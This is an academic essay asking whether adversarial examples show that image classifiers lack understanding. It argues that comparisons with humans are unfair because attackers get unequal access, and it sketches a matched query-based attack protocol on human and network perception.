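For a weak search, we set $s$ to 7% because an attack on the robust Swin-L that used only labels succeeded about 7% as often as one with full access. Nobody knows the right figure for people, and the starting probabilities below are only illustrations.

| Probability before the search | After a weak search fails (7% power) | After a moderate search fails (50%) | After a strong search fails (95%) |
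|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 48% | 33% | 5% |

Someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that such a change exists should lower that estimate only slightly if a weak search fails to find one, but should nearly abandon the idea if a strong search fails. Someone who starts at 10% can reasonably stay doubtful after a weak search fails, but almost all of that doubt comes from their other reasons, such as the importance of shape.

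Early attacks on networks were often weak. Shafahi and colleagues list many defences that seemed to work until somebody designed a better attack. For example, an early form of adversarial training stopped the fast gradient sign method but failed against multi-step attacks. This history is a reason to assume a low $s$ for a new kind of target, but it is not a reason to assume a high $p$ for people.

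Repeating a weak search helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. If a change exists, ten independent searches with 7% power would have a 52% chance of finding it. If all ten failed, a 30% starting probability that such a change exists would fall to 17%. But if all ten used similar surrogate models, they might all miss the same weakness, and the last nine would add almost no evidence. This is a serious concern for attacks on people, since even robust models predict people's choices less well than other people do.

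## What would a fair comparison require?

Psychologists often have to compare minds that can't take the same test, such as those of infants and adults. They separate competence (what a creature knows or could do in principle) from performance (what it does in a particular test). For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But when experimenters showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface. The babies apparently did expect unsupported objects to fall, and their poor motor control had hidden this.

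A system can fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because of something superficial, such as the sharpness of its vision or the answers it is allowed to give. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) asks researchers to distinguish between these explanations when they compare machines with humans. Some differences remain under a fairer test. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is better evidence of a real difference than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

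Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Put human limits on the machine, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they attacked networks through a model of the retina.
- Put machine limits on people, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a network's labels.
- Give each system its own version of the task, much as an experimenter might reward a rat with water and a child with stickers.

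Later work weakened two of Firestone's examples. Retinal blur made no reliable difference in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, and people agreed with networks' labels much less often when the alternative labels were plausible.

Researchers usually draw the distinction to defend a system that has done badly. The access objection applies it to people, who have done well but perhaps only because nobody has tested them hard. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other creatures against an inflated idea of human ability.

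### Crops chosen for people and crops chosen for networks

The clearest precedent for the access problem comes from research on cropped photographs. Experimenters trimmed each picture until most people could no longer recognise the object, then measured the "recognition gap", the drop in the proportion of correct answers between the smallest crop people could recognise and a slightly smaller or blurrier one. The gap averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision programs tested on the same crops. The experimenters concluded that people rely on features and processes that the programs lack.

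But those crops had been found by testing people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of search on a network, and its gap on the resulting crops was 0.99. The paper also describes another study that chose crops using a network and found a fairly large gap for the network and a small one for people. In each case, the system used for the search looked fragile and the other looked stable.

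Most tests of people with adversarial examples use attacks chosen for their effect on models rather than on people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, restricted the models to the ten labels that its six human participants could choose from. People scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, while some models did much worse. But the researchers had picked this attack, which lays a geometric pattern over the picture, because it was the most successful against some of the models.

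Even a difference that survives a careful comparison may be specific to the networks tested. As an example of a lasting difference, Firestone said that networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, the best network failed after a million examples. But when Funke and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on problems of this kind, it did well after 28,000 examples.

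### Tests that find what people can't report

In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) studied recordings that a speech-recognition program recognizes as commands but that sound like noise to people. In earlier research, listeners had tried to write down the words, and none succeeded. Lepori and Firestone gave 500 people easier tasks, such as completing a familiar phrase or solving a simple sum spoken in the distorted voice. In one task, described in the 2020 preprint, people heard each of 54 clips forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. In all five experiments, people showed some understanding of recordings they could not easily transcribe.

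Asking someone to name the object in an attacked photograph is a similarly insensitive test, because it can miss an influence that shows up when people compare two altered pictures side by side. But it would be unfair to count a two-point shift in people's choices as a successful attack while requiring a changed label from a network. A fair comparison would apply each measure to both people and networks, as Veerabadran and colleagues did when they gave a network the same paired choices as people.

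### Whose answers count?

Some comparisons use very little human data. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) mentions a claim, based on one person's answers, that a classifier beat people. The paper recommends pilot tests, random trial orders and attention checks, and advises against using members of the research team as participants.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) checked the official answers to nine language and reasoning tests by asking 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting real human answers and treating them as a distribution rather than a single correct label. For attacks, researchers should therefore measure how much people disagree before a change to the input and how far the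 change shifts the distribution of their answers.

They also distinguish "human-level" performance, meaning equal scores, from "human-like" performance, meaning similar patterns of errors and uncertainty. A network and a group of people might fail on the same share of attacked pictures but make different mistakes, so a comparison should record which wrong answers each gave.

A further problem is that the same epsilon may not be equally demanding for both. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, faced this with blur, low contrast and other distortions. They placed 65 conditions on one scale according to how much each lowered people's accuracy:

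$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}.$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, converted to log-odds, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. A study of attacks could use a similar scale, but it should calibrate the scale with random changes, because if researchers chose an epsilon for each system so that the attack itself did equal damage, they would always find the two equally vulnerable.

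### Less access to machines or more access to people?

The simplest way to equalise access is to restrict attacks on networks to what is possible against people. The attacker sees only labels, makes a few thousand queries and gets noisy answers. If the network still fails and people don't, gradients and huge numbers of queries can't explain the difference. But if neither fails, researchers learn little, because a restricted attack can make a vulnerable system look secure, as happened with the robust Swin-L.

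Researchers can also give an attacker more access to people by using surrogate models, brain recordings or adaptive querying, in which each answer determines the next question. A successful attack shows that people can be fooled, but a failed one may only mean that the surrogate or the recordings were poor. Nobody knows how close any of these methods comes to full access.

Psychologists already have well-tested methods for adaptive querying. One is Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which works like this:

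1. Show a person the current picture beside a slightly different one, and ask which looks more like a dog, for example.
2. Make the chosen picture the current one.
3. Propose another variation and ask again.

The method assumes that a person picks the new picture, $x^*$, over the current one, $x$, with probability

$$\frac{\pi(x^*)}{\pi(x)+\pi(x^*)},$$

where $\pi$ measures how well a picture fits the person's idea of a dog. If so, the chain eventually visits pictures in proportion to $\pi$ and spends most of its time on good examples of dogs.

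A choice between two pictures gives at most one bit of information. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) replaced this choice with a slider that changes one feature of the picture at a time, which people move to the best position. In one experiment, people adjusted ten features of computer-generated faces to match words such as "trustworthy" or "serious". The researchers averaged five answers at each step, and one pass through the features, or 50 answers, was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches. Averaging also cancels some of the noise in the answers, which suits an attacker because it moves the search away from sampling typical pictures and towards finding the best one.

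Researchers can also collect large numbers of answers from people. For *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018), Peterson, Suchow and colleagues collected 41,600 adaptive choices from 650 people. Each person made 64 comparisons in about five minutes, starting where the previous person had stopped.

However, these methods search for good examples of a category, not faint changes to a picture of something else. They also work best with a small number of features. Peterson and colleagues changed the inputs to an image generator rather than individual pixels, because random pixel changes rarely alter a picture in a meaningful way. An attacker could adapt the idea by computing ten faint patterns on surrogate models and using people's answers to decide how much of each to add. This would reduce the search from 150,528 values to ten, but it would miss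 any weakness that the ten patterns don't cover.

Researchers can run the same procedures on machines. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) used them to compare GPT-4's associations between objects and colours with people's. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) adapted them to models that accept images as well as text. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people's judgements of how similar two pictures looked guided an attack's search for changes, but the target was still a network.

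A third option is to vary the query budget and epsilon, the limit on the change, for both systems and report success as a curve. A single success rate can mislead because it depends on these settings. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports that raising epsilon from 10 to 18 increased one attack's success rate from 76% to 98.6% and reduced the average number of queries from about 5,290 to 2,640. Curves for both systems would show whether fooling people takes ten times as many queries as fooling a network, or whether people are never fooled in the range tested.

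But curves take a lot of data, and they can't show what happens beyond the largest budget. Queries to networks and people also aren't equivalent, since a network's noiseless answer usually carries more information than a person's. The best plan is probably to combine all three approaches by using surrogates and adaptive queries against people, running the same restricted attack against networks, and reporting results at several budgets.

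### A matched attack on people and networks (author's illustration)

Suppose researchers choose 20 photographs of familiar things and a wrong target label for each, such as "gibbon" for a panda. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 brightness levels, the usual limit for robust ImageNet models. For each photograph, 100 people give the attacker 100 answers each, 10,000 in total, and each answer is only a label.

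The attack has four steps:

1. Compute ten faint patterns on surrogate models, each of which pushes the photograph towards the target label.
2. Make two mixtures of the patterns, keeping the total change within the limit. Show both to all 100 people, one at a time, with two buttons such as "panda" and "gibbon".
3. Keep the mixture that got more answers of "gibbon", and make a variation of it to test in the next round. Fifty rounds use up the 10,000 answers.
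4. Test the final picture on new people.

If the photograph were clear, everyone would label both mixtures "panda" and the attacker would learn nothing. During the search, the researchers therefore add visual noise until people label the unaltered photograph correctly about 75% of the time. If, on average, 25% of people then label one mixture "gibbon" and 30% label the other "gibbon", the better one will score higher in nearly four out of five rounds of 100 answers each. Improvement is slow, but 50 rounds allow many small gains.

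Then the researchers run the same attack on networks with the same photographs, patterns, buttons and budget. They have to match both how often the networks are right and how consistent they are. They can set accuracy by changing the amount of noise in the picture. For consistency, they show people some pictures twice, with identical noise. A person who says "gibbon" with probability $p$ gives the same answer both times with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The researchers then make the network choose "gibbon" at random with probability

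$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\ell_g-\ell_p)}},$$

where $\ell_g$ and $\ell_p$ are its scores for "gibbon" and "panda". They adjust $\gamma$ until the network repeats itself as often as people do. Harrison and colleagues use the same formula for people's noisy choices. It makes answers least consistent when the options are close, as human answers are, whereas flipping a fixed share of the network's labels would not.

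For the final test, the researchers remove the visual noise, give people unlimited time, and offer ten labels and a "can't tell" button. Borji's recommended protocol for testing people on attacked images includes such a button, random changes of equal size for comparison, and a rule that nobody sees the same photograph at two levels of change. In this test, 600 new people could each see one version of every photograph: unaltered, attacked, or with the attack's pattern flipped. Each version would then get 200 answers. If at least 115 of the 200 people chose "gibbon" for the attacked panda, that would be good evidence that most viewers would do the same.

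The original 100 people also take the final test. If the picture fools new people much more often than it fools the original group, the original group has probably learned to resist it through experience with the attack. The networks need a similar comparison between frozen copies and copies that update themselves during the search without help from developers.

The search would take 200,000 answers, or about 167 hours of work at 3 seconds each. At $12 an hour, the rate paid in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the search would cost about $2,000, and the final test would add about $120. Platform fees, instructions and attention checks would raise the total, and repeating the search at four values of epsilon would quadruple its cost, but money is not the main obstacle.

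The main weakness is the surrogates, because if the ten patterns come from networks, they will work better against a network than against a person. To reduce this bias, the researchers could choose surrogates that predict the target networks' answers only about as well as they predict people's. They should also attack the target networks with full access, to measure what share of the failures the restricted attack finds. If that share is small, people's resistance to the restricted attack would be weak evidence that they are robust. The share might differ for people, but measuring it on networks is better than guessing.

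### What does an attack on 100 people attack?

When 100 people supply the answers, the attacker looks for a change that works on the group. Suppose each person's weakness has a shared part and a personal part, and the personal parts are equally large and point in unrelated directions. Averaging over 100 people leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the personal part to a tenth of its size, because unrelated directions mostly cancel. The attack would therefore find weaknesses common to human vision but miss those specific to one viewer.

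The right comparison for such a group is a set of 100 different networks that each answer 100 queries. A single network would be the wrong comparison, and so would 100 copies of it, because copies share every weakness. Ideally, the networks would disagree with each other about as much as people do. Researchers could choose the set to match people's 81.3% rate of agreement on the pictures that divided robust models, though finding 100 networks that differ enough might be hard.

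Comparing people fairly with a single network would require one person to give all 10,000 answers. This would take a little over eight hours, which could be spread over several days. The attacker could then find that person's particular weaknesses, but the person would also get tired and learn what to look for.

The table lists the conditions to match in either version.

| Condition | People | Networks |
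|---|---|---|
| Target | One person, or 100 different people | One network, or 100 different networks |
| Pictures and limit | The same photographs and epsilon | The same, after similar blur and changes in screen brightness |
| Knowledge of the target | Surrogates that partly predict people's answers | Surrogates that predict the networks about equally well |
| Query budget | 10,000 answers per photograph | 10,000 answers per photograph |
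| Form of answer | Two labels in the search, ten and "can't tell" in the test | The same, with "can't tell" for low confidence |
| Accuracy during the search | About 75% on unaltered photographs | About 75%, with the picture noise adjusted |
| Consistency | Measured by showing pictures twice | Random choices with the same consistency |
| Learning | New people and people from the search | Frozen copies and copies that update themselves |
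| Controls | Unaltered pictures and flipped changes | The same |
| Success | Most answers are the target label | The same |

Researchers also need correct labels that don't depend on the answers they are testing, and they need to keep changes to the image small enough that those labels still apply. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a change of at most 8 levels made a picture of a house look like a road to most observers.

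### Fair for what purpose?

A security assessor has no reason to match attackers' access to humans and machines. If criminals can buy a copy of the software behind a face-recognition gate, the assessor should attack it with exact gradients and as many queries as the criminals could make. The assessor should also test a human guard against realistic attacks, such as disguises, distraction and a plausible story. Limiting the attack on the gate to 10,000 noisy labels, to make the comparison with the guard fair, would hide a real danger.

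Lepori and Firestone similarly distinguish the practical importance of adversarial examples, as security threats, from their theoretical importance, as evidence that people and machines perceive differently. Ying and colleagues also limit their advice to tests of whether a machine is human-like. So the objection that fairness depends on the purpose is correct, but it doesn't justify the usual argument from adversarial examples, which draws a conclusion about minds from attacks designed to assess security.

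Even for claims about minds, it is unclear which human limits a comparison should match. Firestone treats the limits of the eye as superficial, since the interesting processing happens in the mind. Noise is harder to classify, because much of it seems to arise in the brain's computations. Adding noise to a network removes a real difference from people if noise is part of how people see, but leaving it out gives people an unfair advantage if it only hides how they see. Researchers could run the attack on networks with and without added noise. If the networks fail equally often, that comparison doesn't depend on how noise is classified.

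### Limits on attacking people

Attacking people, unlike attacking a network, requires their consent. Cowley and colleagues list ethical review among their principles for testing people, and the studies by Ying and colleagues and in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had ethics committee approval and participants' informed consent. The attack outlined above should be able to meet the same standard, since people would only be labelling harmless pictures. If the researchers hid the purpose at first, they would have to explain it afterwards.

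Other ways of giving attackers more access to people would be unacceptable, such as erasing participants' memories between trials, searching for patterns that cause seizures, or implanting electrodes in healthy people just to build a better attack. Researchers also have to let participants leave whenever they like, which affects the results if those who find the task most disturbing or tiring drop out.

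A successful attack might be harmful even if the experiment was not, because nobody can patch human vision. The choice of target therefore matters. A manipulator could benefit from making a politician look trustworthy but would gain little from making a panda look like a gibbon. Harrison and colleagues have already used people's answers to find faces that look trustworthy, although those were new faces and not faint changes to a real person's photograph. Researchers can learn almost as much about whether human vision has such weaknesses by using pictures of animals.

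## What does unequal access do to the argument about understanding?

The argument from adversarial examples concludes that neural networks do not understand what they classify, because small changes fool them (premise 1) and would not fool a system that understood what it saw (premise 3). Premise 2, that people are immune to such changes, is most of the reason to believe premise 3, though the conclusion follows without it.

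The access objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it removes much of the evidence for premise 3. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how much difference this can make:

$$\frac{P(U \mid V)}{P(\text{not } U \mid V)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(V \mid U)}{P(V \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network understands what it sees, and that 95% of systems without understanding are vulnerable, meaning that a well-equipped attacker can fool them with small changes. If only 5% of systems with understanding were also vulnerable, a successful attack would lower the chance that the network understands to 5%. If half of them were, the chance would fall only to 34%, and if 95% were, it would stay at 50%. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real figure for systems with understanding, because no person has faced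 an attacker with full access.

At best, the objection about unequal access returns people to what they believed before they heard about adversarial examples. It gives them no reason to think that networks understand. Resisting attacks wouldn't show understanding either, since a barcode scanner is hard to fool with faint static but doesn't understand the products it scans.

Suppose an attacker made people see gibbons in photographs of pandas. Anyone who kept premise 3 would have to say that people don't understand pandas, even though the fooled viewers could still describe a panda and say what it eats. It would be more reasonable to accept that a system can understand something and still misjudge a picture of it. Someone who mistakes a coat on a chair for a burglar still knows what coats are. A defender of premise 3 could reply that the viewer failed to understand only that one picture. But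 by the same reasoning, the panda attack shows only that GoogLeNet misjudged the altered panda, which nobody disputes.

Some defenders of the argument would not change their minds after any such result. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, use the panda to argue that a network learns spurious correlations about pandas without understanding what it means to be one. They accept that training can make networks more resistant, but they would still deny that a resistant network understands, because they think understanding requires subjective experience. The attack on the panda therefore illustrates a conclusion they hold for other reasons.

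### Do the attacks exploit something real?

Calling the correlations spurious assumes that they have nothing to do with pandas. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this assumption. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

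$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|d\| \leq \epsilon} y\,f(x+d)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust, meaning it helps with ordinary pictures but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

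To find out whether such features exist, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph of a dog, for example, and pick a wrong label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Add the altered photograph to the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

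In one version, they picked the wrong labels at random. In the other, they gave every class its own fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The table shows how often the new networks classified ordinary photographs correctly.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with fewer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
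| Altered, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed labels provide the better evidence. A network that learned from the visible animals in that set would call real dogs cats, so a network could do well only by relying on the faint alterations. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

The alterations therefore contain information useful for recognising real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people decide which features ought to count. They acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, since Nakkiran built some that do not exploit useful features.

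This weakens the comparison with a Potemkin village, because the network is using real patterns. But using a real pattern is not the same as understanding. A teacher might learn to tell who wrote each essay from the brand of paper, and be right for years without reading a word. Whether the network resembles this teacher depends on what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relied too heavily on whiskers would have a poor grasp of cats, but it would still be using part of the cat's appearance.

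Buckner argues that a useful pattern could still be an artefact, something that the method of observation adds. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes how, on sunny days, flickering light in a German forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine. The shimmering pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

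Other patterns might be real features that people can't see. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see striking contrasts in feathers that look dull to people. Buckner thinks researchers can't yet tell which non-robust features are real, like the contrasts in feathers, and which are artefacts, like lens flares. He proposes tracing how each kind arises, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

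Whether the network is responding to artefacts or real features affects what its mistakes imply about its understanding. If it is responding to artefacts, it resembles someone who mistakes a lens flare for an object. Photographers see the same flares but know what causes them, which a classifier doesn't. If the features are real, the network has learned something true about cats that people have missed. It still makes a mistake when an attacker forges the feature, as a bird would if someone painted false markings on a rival, but we wouldn't conclude that the bird doesn't understand feathers. Attacks transfer between networks, which is some evidence against artefacts peculiar to one network. It is weaker evidence against artefacts of deep learning in general, because the networks share so much of their training.

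Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that much of the vulnerability may come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In small test networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. If they are right, a network could have a sound "panda" feature that an attacker disturbs through the features that overlap with it.

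### Are the errors too strange for a system that understands?

A critic of networks can drop the claim that people are immune to adversarial examples and argue instead that networks' errors show a lack of understanding because they differ in kind from people's. For example, networks classify static as a panda, which is unlike the human mistake of confusing a panda with another bear.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and used gradients to change it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They measured the effective dimension of the resulting pictures, which is roughly the number of independent ways the pictures vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072,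 compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Even for the most robust networks it was about 250. In the image-and-caption model CLIP, the pictures that matched a string of random letters varied as widely as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

However, this comparison is itself affected by unequal access. The team used gradients to search for images the network calls cats, but used natural photographs to represent what people call cats. If they had used photographs for both, the two categories would have looked much more alike, because the network recognises most of the same photographs. A real difference remains, since people are much worse than networks at matching static to the networks' labels. People beat chance in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with such images, but not in a later one by Dujmović and colleagues. Nobody knows how many odd pictures a similar search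 would find that people confidently call cats.

Even if the errors are alien, it doesn't follow that the network lacks understanding. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an unfair way of judging machines by human standards, which it calls mechanistic chauvinism: treating any method that differs from the human one as not really competent. If a model learned a general way of adding numbers, it would be good at addition even if no person adds that way. This is a good reply to the objection that networks are strange, but a weaker one to the objection that they are wrong, because the network's method failed on the attacked panda, a picture almost identical to one it had classified correctly.

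The other bias, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. In one study, people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but the people had received instructions and practice. When a later researcher put a few examples in the models' prompt, they did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic while memorised answers still interfered with their output. Their article is about language models, but an attack on an image classifier might work similarly, overriding a sound process rather than revealing the lack of one. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

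When someone mistakes a cat for a dog after a brief glimpse, researchers already give them the benefit of the doubt and blame the short viewing time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to excuse human errors in this way while counting every model error against the model.

A newer version of the argument from strange errors needs no attacker, so the access objection doesn't apply to it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that exams sample only a few questions. A few are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so anyone who answers the key questions correctly almost certainly understands. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding.

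The team asked seven language models to define 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks in each of two categories, producing examples and editing them. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples they were given, while guessing would misclassify 50%.

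These were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and today's models are much more capable. The test also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which many teachers would dispute. But the pattern is a better reason to doubt those models' understanding than the panda example is, because the pattern appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that such failures are hard to interpret. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors reason well and others count how often a name comes up, but the jury has to return a single verdict. Similarly, a model contains many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. It may answer poorly because other mechanisms outweighed a sound one, or answer well through mechanisms that involve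 no understanding. The relevant abilities usually occur together in people, so it is reasonable to infer one from another, but in models they often occur separately.

This reply only partly defends the claim that networks understand. Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding requires sound mechanisms to reliably control the output, and a successful attack removes that control. On their view, a network might understand ordinary pictures of pandas but not attacked ones. Their earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), also separates grasping a concept from knowing facts about it and from grasping a principle that unites those facts. A mistaken label is evidence mainly about how reliably the network applies the concept.

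Sceptics can also defend the more modest conclusion that claims of human-like reasoning lack enough support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this conclusion from limits in robustness and transfer. The access objection doesn't answer this argument, because anyone who claims that models reason like people has to provide evidence.

### What if the system never notices its mistake?

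In one version of the argument, the lack of understanding lies in what happens after an error. A person who learns that they misjudged a picture can look again and work out what went wrong. GoogLeNet would keep labelling the altered panda "gibbon", just as KataGo kept falling for the same trick until its developers retrained it.

The best reply is that learning from a mistake and understanding something now are different abilities. People with severe amnesia can fall for the same trick every day and still understand a conversation while it lasts. Developers also choose to freeze most networks, and networks usually get no feedback when they are wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates the two abilities, crediting current models with substantial functional understanding in limited areas while noting that they lack persistent learning during use.

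The reply is weaker when the argument is about noticing a mistake rather than remembering it. Someone with amnesia can still be puzzled by an odd picture, while a simple classifier can only return labels and scores. This is a good reason to deny that the classifier has the kind of understanding that includes checking one's own judgement. But the reason doesn't depend on adversarial examples, because the classifier can't reconsider its answers to ordinary pictures either. People don't always notice, though. Most participants in the paired-picture experiments were unaware that the alterations had influenced them.

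### What if weak attacks are enough?

Critics can also accept the access objection and restrict the argument to attacks that are feasible against people. An hour's worth of yes-or-no answers is enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on half the images, and some attacks work without any contact with the target network. Attacks built on similar surrogates moved people's choices by only a few percentage points. This difference is the best-supported contrast between people and ordinary networks.

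The contrast between human and machine vulnerability depends partly on which surrogate model the attacker uses, since changes computed on robust models fooled people most of the time, although those changes were larger. The contrast may also reflect a difference in perception rather than understanding. A vision-language model receives its picture through an image encoder, and an attack that corrupts the encoder's output could leave the rest of the model reasoning sensibly about the wrong picture. A plain classifier has no such separate part, so its errors can't be explained this way.

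Adversarial training cut the success rate of one labels-only attack to 1.7% on the robust Swin-L. If failing under weak attack showed a lack of understanding, this training should have taught the network something about what it sees. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives some reason to think it does. When an attacker makes large changes to fool a robust digit-recognition network, the changes become meaningful, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. One reader of the essay objects in a comment that the training only patches symptoms, by making networks rely less on certain features.

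Both views may be partly right. Attacks on robust models also fool people, which suggests that training for robustness brings networks' features closer to those people use. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* found that robust models still gave confident wrong answers to pictures that people labelled consistently, even though the search for those pictures used no gradients.
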